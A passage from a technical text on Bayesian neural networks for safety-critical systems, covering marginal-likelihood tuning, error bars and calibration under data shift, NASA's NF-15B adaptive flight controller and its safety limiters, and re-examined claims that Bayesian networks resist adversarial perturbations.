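Rankings can also vary from run to run. *Interpretable Modelling with Sparse Kernels* (Kandola, 2001) compared three ways of estimating the separate penalties, using synthetic data and real problems such as predicting a metal's strength from its composition. The methods were the Laplace approximation; variational learning, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior; and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of weights from the posterior at random. The first two were numerically unstable and settled in local minima,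 so a ranking from one run of trainbr or a similar program, extended with separate penalties, is weak evidence. Developers should at least repeat the run from different starting values.

In *Parameter Inference Using Probabilistic Techniques*, Mbuvha (2021) applied three such samplers to South African wind data and to credit data, and combined their rankings in a committee. The inputs the committee selected were highly predictive, and dropping the others made the simplest sampler more efficient. A committee reduces the differences between methods, but it would still rank the fire alarm last because all its members use the same data.

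### When the penalty is too strong or too weak

MacKay's loop finds the α with the highest marginal likelihood, which may not give the best predictions. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) tested this difference in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, using data for which they knew the right answer.

One test used Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions instead of on weights. A Gaussian process's length scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably, so a longer length scale means a smoother function. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data sets with a length scale of 4, then estimated the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood. The estimates were too long on average, particularly with fewer than 20 data points, so the fitted functions were smoother than the true ones. This error is easy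 to miss in a safety case because underfitting lowers every sensitivity score.

A second test shows where the bias comes from. The true function was a sum of nine sine waves and nine cosine waves, with coefficients that shrank rapidly as frequency increased. Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 noisy points from it and compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the smaller model, so the data were about 65 billion times more probable under the smaller model.

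The explanation lies in another way of writing the marginal likelihood:

log P(D) = Σₙ log P(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁)

Each term in the marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts one data point after learning from the points before it. The first few terms count as much as the last few, although the model has seen almost no data when it makes those first predictions. The larger model had a vague prior, with the same variance for every coefficient, so its early predictions were poor. After about 50 points it predicted better than the smaller model, but its early predictions kept its marginal likelihood lower until it had seen 297 points.

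Lotfi and colleagues also tried a prior that matched the way the coefficients shrank. The nine-frequency model then did well with both few and many data points, so the prior had been as much at fault as the criterion. A neural network with a single α for all its weights has a similarly crude prior. Engineers who know which effects should be large can reduce the bias by building that knowledge into the prior.

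Maximising the marginal likelihood can also cause overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues used this method to train a small neural network that set the mean of a Gaussian process's prior. The resulting model fitted the training points too closely and gave confident, wrong predictions outside their range. In 1992, MacKay described an extreme case, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be, which has an enormous marginal likelihood but makes worthless predictions. He argued that such a hypothesis should have a tiny prior probability and that people rarely propose one, but a search over thousands of adjustable settings can arrive at something similar.

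This risk is small in ordinary use of MacKay's loop, because one or two settings can't memorise a data set. The risk grows with every penalty, prior average or other setting that the developer lets the program adjust.

### Deep networks

MacKay's loop requires a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. The table has 441 entries for a network with 21 weights and would have about 2 × 10¹⁶ for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. Researchers therefore keep only part of the table, such as its diagonal or separate blocks for each layer.

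Repeated training is another obstacle. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the original procedure, in which the developer retrains the network from scratch each time α changes. In 2021, Immer and colleagues proposed adjusting α during a single training run instead. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compared this with adjusting α after training on four standard regression data sets, and found that adjusting it during training gave the best results early in training. But each adjustment normally requires a pass through all the training data. *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023) derived lower bounds on the Laplace estimate that a program can calculate from small batches, with some loss of accuracy.

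The main reason to compute the marginal likelihood is that trial and error is impractical with many penalties. Testing every combination of five values for each of 20 penalties would take 5²⁰ training runs, or about 95 trillion. A program can instead use the slope of the marginal likelihood with respect to each penalty to adjust all 20 at once.

The Laplace estimate has faults beyond those of the marginal likelihood itself. It describes the posterior around one minimum, but a deep network has many. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that depends on a single weight w only through sin(w), so that w and w + 2π give the same predictions. Widening the prior brings in good and bad weights at about the same rate, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate includes only one of the good regions, so it falls as the prior widens. Using it to set α would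 therefore favour too strong a penalty.

Reordering the hidden units of a tanh network, or reversing the signs of all the weights attached to one of them, leaves the output unchanged, so a network with four hidden units has 4! × 2⁴ = 384 equivalent copies of every solution. MacKay noted that multiplying the estimate by the number of copies corrects for this. Minima that correspond to different functions can't be corrected for in the same way, because nobody knows how many there are.

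The estimate also depends on which parameters the developer uses to describe the network. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) rewrote trained image classifiers using different parameters. The measured curvature rose or fell greatly, but the gap between training and test accuracy stayed the same. A curvature figure in a safety case therefore means little unless the developer states which parameters it refers to, and comparing such figures across designs is risky.

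### Whether the marginal likelihood predicts generalisation

In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, also from 1992, MacKay reported a good correlation between marginal likelihood and generalisation for models well matched to the problem. He treated a poor correlation as a sign of faulty assumptions. Lotfi and colleagues tested the claim on modern networks by training 25 image classifiers of different depths and widths on two standard sets of small photographs. They ranked the classifiers by the Laplace estimate of marginal likelihood and compared the ranking with test accuracy.

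The result depended on α. With α fixed at 100, networks with higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As α fell to 0.1 and then to 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, so the network with the highest marginal likelihood was one of the least accurate. Yet α had little effect on the networks' accuracy. When Lotfi and colleagues let the marginal likelihood set α during training, the correlation across all the networks became positive again, and it was stronger with a separate α for each layer than with one α for the whole network. With one α, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks and became positive only when the comparison included residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

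Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first terms of the sum above and keeps only those for predictions the model makes after training on most of the data. It correlated positively with accuracy at every α they tried, although the largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident. It was also higher for the better model in the sine-wave example. The remaining terms resemble a test on held-back data, so the method loses some of the original appeal of using all the data at once, and they accept that a developer can still overfit by maximising it.

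*Hyperparameter Optimization through Neural Network Partitioning* (2023) defends the marginal likelihood by citing theorems in which a higher marginal likelihood gives a tighter upper limit on the error on new data. Lotfi and colleagues accept this connection but argue that it does not justify using the marginal likelihood to choose between models, because the model with the tighter limit can still have the higher error. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews both sides and concludes that the marginal likelihood predicts performance on new data reasonably well and is a reasonable way to select models. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a later commentary on the work of Lotfi and colleagues, finds that the best criterion depends on the purpose of the model.

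The two sides disagree more about choosing between architectures than about setting the penalty for one. The negative correlations came mostly from comparing different networks at an arbitrary, fixed α. Using the marginal likelihood to set α for a single network is safer, especially with plenty of data, because the underfitting bias fades as data accumulate. In either case, the developer of a safety-critical network has to measure its error on independent data. Those data will reveal a poor α if it matters under ordinary conditions, and simulated faults will reveal some of the problems that appear only under other conditions.

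Engineers who use the method have begun to repeat the objection. *Prevention of Overfitting on Mesh-Structured Data Regressions with a Modified Laplace Operator* (2025) warns that maximising the marginal likelihood can both underfit and overfit, and quotes the conclusion of Lotfi and colleagues that marginal likelihood is not the same as generalisation. The study still maximises it to tune Gaussian processes, because the gradients take little computation and the results are often good. The study also adds a separate safeguard against overfitting based on the Laplace operator, a sum of second derivatives that is unrelated to the Laplace approximation. This safeguard measures how sharply the fitted function bends, so it can catch oscillations between data points that a high marginal likelihood would not reveal.

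## Error bars and their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian regularisation produces only the most probable set of weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network predicts with the whole posterior distribution over weights. The more the outputs from plausible sets of weights differ, the wider the error bar the network can attach to its prediction. Developers would like the error bar to widen on unfamiliar inputs, but whether it does depends on the prior, the type of network and the method used to approximate the posterior.

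### From uncertain weights to an error bar

In the Laplace approximation, the posterior has covariance A⁻¹, where A is the curvature of the penalised error M at its minimum. Let g be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, at a given input x. A small change Δw in the weights changes the output by about gᵀΔw, so the variance of the prediction is

σ²(x) = 1/β + gᵀ A⁻¹ g

The derivation is the same as for sensor noise, with errors in the weights instead of the inputs. The first term is the noise in the targets, which would remain even if someone knew the ideal weights. The second is the uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as data accumulate. If the errors are Gaussian, a 95% error bar extends 1.96σ on either side of the prediction. The formula uses a single β, so if the noise grows with engine load, the error bar will be too narrow at high load and too wide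 at low load.

The second term depends on x through g. Suppose that n training examples all have the same input, and that before training the weight uncertainty gave the output there a variance of r. After training, this variance is

r / (1 + nβr)

One training example at an input is enough to bring the variance due to the weights there below the noise variance 1/β, and for a large number n of examples at that input it is close to 1/(nβ). In *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995), Williams, Qazaz, Bishop and Zhu derived a more general result for models that are linear in their weights. They proved an upper bound which shows that error bars near the training data are much smaller than under the prior, and showed that where data are dense, the variance due to the weights can be roughly inversely proportional to the density. This supports reading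 a wide error bar as a sign of sparse data, but the inverse relationship applies to dense regions, while a safety assessor is more concerned about empty ones.

### When the two sensors disagree

In the two-sensor example from the previous section, the data had a curvature of 200 in the agreement direction and 0.02 in the disagreement direction. The input (1, 1) tests only agreement, and the input (1, −1) tests only disagreement. The standard deviations due to weight uncertainty are therefore √(2/(200 + α)) and √(2/(0.02 + α)):

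| Input | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1, −1) | 1.40 | 0.45 |

With α = 1, this part of the error bar is 14 times as wide when the sensors disagree as when they agree, which is what a developer would hope for. But almost all of the width at (1, −1) comes from the developer's choice of α. The standard deviation there was 1.41 before training, and the 100 training examples reduced it only to 1.40. Raising α to 10 cuts the width by two-thirds without any new data. The error bar therefore mostly reflects the prior when an input is far from the training data.

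This matters if the prior is wrong, as it could be in the filter example. If the least-squares weights (10, −9) are correct, the correct output at (1, −1) is 19. With α = 1, the network predicts 0.37 with a standard deviation of 1.72, including the noise, so the correct output is nearly 11 standard deviations from the prediction.

### Very distant inputs

The hidden units' activation function also affects the error bar. Suppose y = v tanh(wx), and v has a standard deviation of 0.05 after training. At large x the unit is saturated, so a small change in w has almost no effect and only the uncertainty in v matters. The standard deviation of y due to weight uncertainty is therefore 0.05 at both x = 10 and x = 1,000, even though there are no data near x = 1,000. With ReLU units, which are linear for positive inputs, the effect of w grows with x, so the error bar keeps widening.

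ReLU classifiers have a different problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes almost completely confident as an input moves away from the data in nearly any direction, because its scores grow without limit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian posterior over the last layer alone can prevent this in two-class problems, because the uncertainty in the score then grows as fast as the score does. If the mean score stays at twice its standard deviation as both grow, the averaged probability levels off near 97.7%, the chance that the score is positive. That is still far too high for an input unlike anything in training, so the method only partly fixes the overconfidence.

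### Five ways to approximate the posterior

Developers approximate a deep network's posterior in five main ways:

- The Laplace approximation keeps part of A, sometimes only the block for the last layer.
- Variational methods usually treat every weight as independent.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as approximate Bayesian inference, switches off random units at prediction time and measures how much the output varies.
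- Deep ensembles, from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree.
- Sampling methods include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The two-sensor model is simple enough to calculate what each would give. These are the standard deviations due to the weights, with α = 1:

| Method | At (1, 1) | At (1, −1) |
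|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, or sampling with enough draws | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Independent weights (variational, or diagonal of A) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Dropout of one input in ten | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ensemble trained fully on the same data | 0 | 0 |

Treating the weights as independent gives each one the uncertainty it would have if the other were known exactly. The data determine the sum of the weights very well, so each weight looks well determined, and the error bar at (1, −1) is ten times too narrow. The dropout error bar, computed here with weights (0.68, 0.31), depends on the size of the weights and not on how well the data determine them, so it would be 0.25 even after a million examples. The ensemble fails because a linear model with a penalty has only one minimum, so every member ends up with the same weights.

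A linear model is the worst case for an ensemble, whereas the members of a deep ensemble usually settle in different minima and disagree on new inputs. The independent-weight methods also have their fault in nonlinear networks. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, neither independent Gaussian weights nor dropout can give much more uncertainty between two well-separated groups of data than within them. An assessor would want the error bar to widen in such a gap between clusters of operating points.

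### Calibration when the data change

Error bars are calibrated if they contain the true value as often as their confidence level implies. In a calibrated classifier, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error, a common measure, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Error bars can be well calibrated on average and still fail completely on rare inputs. Suppose that 1% of a system's inputs are unfamiliar. If its 95% error bars contain the true value for 96% of the familiar inputs and none of the unfamiliar ones, their overall coverage is 95.04%, almost exactly the intended 95%.

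Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several of these methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). In one test, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to a standard set of small photographs, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption grew. Rescaling a network's confidence to match held-out data worked well on clean photographs but much less well on corrupted ones, so calibration on ordinary data was a poor guide to calibration under shift. Deep ensembles did best on most tests, and as few as five members gave most of the benefit. Variational methods were promising on the small image sets but hard to train on larger ones.

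Ensembles might have outperformed the other methods because those methods approximate the posterior badly. If so, a better approximation should do better still. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues tested this by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for image classifiers on 512 specialised processors, far more than a developer would normally use. On data like the training set, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles, but it did surprisingly badly under shift. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, averaging over the posterior gave 44% accuracy, while a single network with the most probable weights reached 69%.

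*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, traces this to directions in which the training inputs never vary. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels near the corners are always black. As with the fire alarm that never sounded in training, the most probable weights on those pixels are zero, but the posterior leaves the weights as uncertain as the prior did. If 100 such pixels brighten by 0.1 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the input to a hidden unit shifts randomly by about 1 in each sampled network, while the most probable network is unaffected.

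The researchers proposed priors that keep weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. These priors make the average more accurate, but they can also remove the warning that a large error bar gives on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-sensor example, a prior whose variances matched those of the inputs would cut the standard deviation at (1, −1) from 1.40 to 0.02. This would suit a developer who wants the network to keep answering sensibly despite irrelevant noise, but not one who relies on the error bar to reveal a sensor fault. Developers should state in the safety case which of these they need, because the same prior may not serve both.

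### The cold-posterior dispute

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues found another reason to doubt the posterior in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They replaced the posterior exp(−M) with

exp(−M/T)

where T is called the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. A lower temperature concentrates the distribution around the best-fitting weights. If the model and prior were right, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average, but in their tests on images and film reviews much lower temperatures did better.

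Aitchison (2021) attributed the cold posterior effect to data curation, arguing that people who build standard image sets discard pictures with disputed labels, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the model assumes and deserve more weight. Izmailov and colleagues found little need for a cold posterior in their experiments and attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on shifted or flipped copies of each image. But Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2022) still found the effect after building augmentation into the model in a principled way. The effect probably has more than one cause, and all the proposed causes are mismatches between the model's assumptions and the way people collected or used the data.

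The temperature T directly affects the width of the error bar because, in the Laplace approximation, it multiplies the variance due to the weights. At T = 0.1, the standard deviation at (1, −1) falls from 1.40 to 0.44, almost the same as if α had been 10. Choosing T to improve accuracy on held-back data can therefore shrink the error bars on unfamiliar inputs that those data do not contain. Any report of a Bayesian network's error bars should state T along with α and β.

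### Larger networks

Recent research has made some of these methods practical for large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) trained networks including the language model GPT-2 from scratch, using nearly the same amount of computation as a standard optimiser and producing better uncertainty estimates. Its method still treats the weights as independent, the assumption that failed in the two-sensor example. For sampling, Sommer, Robnik and colleagues (2025) combined an ensemble with a faster sampler in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, and reported speeds up to ten times those of a leading alternative.

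For large language models, developers often restrict the posterior to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the original model fixed. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) restricted it further with ScalaBL, which needs only about 1,000 parameters beyond the adapter's own. They applied it to a model four times the size of those in earlier work. The resulting uncertainty covers what the adapter learned from the fine-tuning data but not the billions of fixed weights, so if the original model is confidently wrong, the adapter's posterior may not reveal it.

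### Measuring novelty directly

A monitor can also measure how unusual the input is without using the output, as Nabney and colleagues recommended for safety-critical systems. A simple measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input lies from the average of the training data, in standard deviations along each direction, allowing for correlation. In the two-sensor example, (1, 1) has a distance of 1 and (1, −1) has a distance of 100, whatever the value of α.

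The distance also reacts to small faults. If both sensors should read 1 but sensor 2 drifts to 1.1, the difference between them is five times its usual size, which a monitor could easily detect. The total error bar widens by less than 1%, which is reasonable because with α = 1 the drift moves the output by only 0.03. A system that must report a failing sensor therefore needs the distance, which measures how familiar the input is, even if the error bar describes the accuracy of the output perfectly.

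Novelty is much harder to measure for images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate the probability density of photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that the models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers. A monitor that flagged only low densities would have passed the house numbers as familiar. Even a monitor that measured novelty correctly could raise an alarm over a new combination of harmless readings, or miss a wrong output on a familiar input.

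### The NASA F-15: a network that learns in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tried Bayesian error bars on a network that was meant to meet unfamiliar conditions. Engineers added a neural network to the controls of a heavily modified F-15 to help the pilot after damage, such as a jammed control surface. The network kept learning in flight, so no test beforehand could cover every set of weights it might reach. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe how the controller worked:

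1. The pilot moves the stick, and a reference model converts this into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would make.
2. A simplified model of the F-15, run in reverse, calculates the control-surface positions needed to produce that rotation.
3. A conventional feedback controller corrects the difference between the desired and actual rotation.
4. The neural network adds a further correction, and adjusts its weights 80 times a second to reduce the error that remains.

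If a surface jams, the model in step 2 no longer matches the aircraft, and the network has to learn the difference within seconds. The network was a Sigma-Pi network, which multiplies functions of its inputs and sums the products using adjustable weights. The output is linear in those weights, so for a Gaussian posterior the variance formula above needs no straight-line approximation.

*A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, presents the Confidence Tool, the software that calculated the error bars. It uses the history of the training data and the current weights to place a 95% error bar around the network's correction. Gupta and Schumann tested it in three simulated runs, each with a pilot command after 1.5 seconds. With an undamaged aircraft, the correction was small, and the error bar widened briefly while the network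 adapted. In the other two runs, a control surface stuck at the moment of the command, at a different angle in each run. The corrections were much larger and the error bars much wider. In the third run, where the damage had brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, the correction swung in large waves and the error bar was extremely wide.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues repeated the exercise on NASA's F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound. This time the failure affected the canards, small movable surfaces in front of the wings. The error bar was narrow before the failure, widened sharply after it, then became much narrower during later pilot commands. They took this as a clear sign that the network was adapting to the failure.

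In these runs, the width of the error bar responded to damage in the right direction. This does not establish calibration, because neither study measured how often the error bar contained the correct value. Gupta and Schumann also describe the plotted lines as both the variance and the 95% limits, but a variance of 0.04 corresponds to 95% limits of ±0.39. For a network that updates 80 times a second, even a perfectly calibrated 95% error bar would miss the correct value four times a second on average.

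A narrow error bar also doesn't mean that the aircraft handles well, because a network can settle on the best correction available to it and still leave the aircraft handling worse than before the damage. In a separate analysis, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues compared the undamaged aircraft with a damaged one after the network had finished adapting. The natural frequency of the pitch response fell from 2.9 to 2.02 radians per second, making the aircraft more sluggish, and the effective delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds.

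In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning Systems*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues list as a further weakness that the tool can't distinguish a locally best set of weights from the best overall. They also suggest that a modified version could guarantee a maximum error for certification. A Gaussian error bar can't set such a limit by itself, because a Gaussian gives some probability to errors of any size.

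### Which weights to worry about

A wide error bar does not show which weights caused it, so Schumann and Liu (2006), in *Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller*, added two measures for individual parameters. Parameter sensitivity is how strongly a weight affects the output, and parameter confidence is how reliable the weight's current value is. Schumann and Liu defined both for the Sigma-Pi network and for the Dynamic Cell Structure, a network type the project had used earlier, and tested them on the F-15 control system.

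In the variance formula, the sensitivities are the entries of g, and the uncertainty of each weight comes from the diagonal of A⁻¹. A weight that strongly affects the output and is poorly determined deserves attention first. But examining weights individually can mislead when their errors are correlated. In the two-sensor example with α = 1, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.70. Treating the weights as independent gives an output standard deviation of 0.99 at both inputs, but the correct values are 0.10 and 1.40. Both weights look unreliable, but their sum is known precisely, and the output depends only on that sum when the sensors agree.

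This could easily happen in an aircraft. During the formation flights described below, the pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally, so pitch and roll rose and fell together. Such data contain little information about the separate effects of pitch and roll.

### What happened in flight

For the flight tests, software froze the left stabilator, a tail surface that provides much of the pitch and roll control. Two pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). With no failure, both gave fine tracking a 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for fine tracking with the failure:

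| Stabilator position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° from trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| 0° from trim | B | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

The network generally improved the pitch response, but pilot B twice experienced a rolling oscillation in which his own corrections sustained the motion. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight, which fed the roll motion into the pitch control. A second weight could have cancelled this effect, but it hardly changed because the errors during the oscillation fell within the network's dead zone, the range of small errors that the engineers had set it to ignore as trivial.

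The published flight results do not include the Confidence Tool's error bars. They might have given no warning anyway, because the weights had largely settled and the network was receiving almost no error signal in roll. The best clue came from a sensitivity analysis after the flight, in which Bosworth and Williams-Hayes fixed the weights at their recorded values in a linear model, changed them one at a time, and found that setting the first weight to zero or increasing the second restored a normal roll response.

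The engineers then redesigned the network by changing its inputs, using a single smaller dead zone for each axis, slowing learning during large commands and adding weight decay. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report average fine-tracking ratings of 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the new one. In one rolling manoeuvre, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. They caution that a definitive rating would need more data. Their design also slows learning when "neural network confidence" is low, but they calculate this confidence from the network's output and learning signal and do not link it to the Bayesian tool.

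### The limits that protected the aircraft

The network ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers mainly feared a hardover, a false command that moves a control surface rapidly and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the protection against this, which ran on the aircraft's separate flight control computers.

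The first layer was an envelope monitor, which switched the network off and returned the aircraft to its conventional controls if the speed, altitude, rotation or acceleration left a permitted range. In simulation, this was not enough. After a pitch hardover, the monitor acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, the monitor never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within the limit.

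The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which places a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. The window drifts slowly, so a command that keeps moving in one direction soon reaches the window's edge. The limiter then slows the command and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft returns to its conventional controls.

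In a simulated hardover after a canard failure, the peak acceleration was about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. Loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the limiter, but stayed well below 80%, the most the engineers would accept, when it was active. The engineers tested this by inserting a hardover at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. During the largest simulated failures, the limiter sometimes acted too readily and disconnected the network within moments.

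The limits that Larson and colleagues describe do not depend on error bars. This is appropriate because a failed computer can send a false command even when the posterior over the weights is narrow. The limiter needs to measure only how far and how fast the command is moving, and the engineers could test it against a hardover without knowing what the network had learned.

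## Whether Bayesian networks resist adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations cause errors in most networks trained in the usual way. A Bayesian neural network might do better because it averages the outputs of many sampled networks, and a change that misleads one may not mislead the rest. Its error bar might also widen on the altered input, which would serve as a warning. Published experiments have supported both ideas, but their results have largely not held up when re-examined.

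### Why averaging might cancel an attack

Most attacks, including projected gradient descent, follow the gradient of the error with respect to the input. Against a Bayesian network, the attacker needs this gradient averaged over the posterior. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that this average is zero in an ideal limit.

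Their argument starts from the data manifold, the thin surface that data such as photographs of handwritten digits occupy within the space of all possible images. If a network is right everywhere on this surface, an attack can succeed only by moving the input off it, where the training data don't constrain the output. For every such network whose output rises in some direction off the surface, there is another that fits the data equally well and whose output falls at the same rate in that direction. If the prior gives both networks equal probability, so does the posterior, and their slopes cancel when their outputs are averaged.

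The two-sensor example shows the cancellation. If the sensors had agreed exactly in training, all the data would lie on the line x₁ = x₂ and would not determine how the output responds when the sensors disagree. In response to a disagreement, the output would rise in half the sampled networks and fall in the other half, so the average would not change. The sensors actually differed by about 0.02 in training, which was enough, with α = 1, to give an average output of 0.37 at (1, −1).

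In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the 2020 conclusion as a conjecture and prove a version of it. Their proof relies on an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaving like a Gaussian process, and it requires the data to lie on a flat surface. It covers only the average slope, so each sampled network can still be easy to attack. In a small test with data along the line x₁ = x₂, they also measured the average slope at right angles to the line. With 512 hidden units, the slope was 0.013 for a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.123 for one trained in the ordinary way. With 16 hidden units, the figures were 0.056 and 0.434.

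The argument therefore assumes very wide networks, an accurate posterior and, in the 2020 version, unlimited data. Carbone and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit, which makes the theorem hard to use in a safety case.

Even a nearly perfect cancellation could leave enough slope for an attacker to use. If the slopes of the sampled networks point in random directions, averaging 100 of them reduces the slope only about tenfold. The simplest attack uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope is as useful as a large one, and small effects add up over hundreds of pixels. The theorem also covers only slopes at points on the surface, while an attack moves the input off it, where the average slope can be different.

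### The experiments in favour

Carbone and colleagues tested their argument on two standard sets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 of its range, and compared random noise of that size with a one-step attack and a repeated attack that takes up to 15 steps. These are the percentages of 500 images that each network still classified correctly:

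| Images and method | Random noise | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Digits, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Clothing, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Clothing, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more harm than either attack. The paper interprets this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, leaving the attacks no gradient to follow, but a faulty attack would produce the same result. A repeated attack should also do at least as much harm as a single-step attack, yet in three rows it did less.

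Bortolussi and colleagues reported less extreme results and added an ordinary network for comparison. The ordinary network withstood the repeated attack on 33% of digits, the variational one on 51%, and the one sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 86%. The last was also the least accurate on undisturbed digits, at 91% compared with 98% for the ordinary network. Across more than 1,000 networks, higher accuracy tended to go with greater robustness in those sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with lower robustness in ordinary ones.

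*Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found significantly higher robustness in a Bayesian network, but the perturbations were made against an ordinary network. The result is relevant if attackers cannot obtain or query the Bayesian network, but it is little evidence of robustness against attackers who can.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

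Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the public code behind four earlier claims, including those of Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues. They found mistakes that had weakened the attacks:

- The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' errors, whereas the attack should use the error of the averaged prediction. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.001 is already fooled, but with the usual logarithmic error its slope carries 500 times the weight of one at 0.5, so the attack spends its effort in the wrong place.
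- Some scores were so large that the computer's arithmetic overflowed and returned gradients of exactly zero. The attack then had no direction to follow, although the network was still vulnerable.
- The code converted scores into probabilities twice. With ten classes, a second conversion turns a probability of 100% into 23%, which distorts the error that the attack is trying to raise.

After correcting these mistakes, Feng and colleagues measured 95.9% accuracy on undisturbed digits for the network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 2.2% under a 40-step attack. The published accuracy under attack was 97.0%, higher than the accuracy with no attack. For the variational network, accuracy under attack was 0.07% instead of the published 93.8%.

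They do not dispute the theory of the infinite limit, but they object that the experiments did not show its effect in real networks. The gradient-free attack that Bortolussi and colleagues also tried doesn't fully answer this objection. It estimates slopes from small changes in the output, so it too can fail if the computer rounds a probability to exactly 1.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, variational learning over the weights, and a newer variational method that works with functions instead of weights. They used a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the range for digits, 0.1 for clothing and 8/255 for small colour photographs, the usual limits in this field. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

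| Images and method | Undisturbed | One-step attack | 40-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| Digits, ordinary training | 99.3 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| Clothing, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.3 | 32.8 | 6.7 |
| Clothing, ordinary training | 92.3 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Photographs, function-based variational | 93.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 93.5 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

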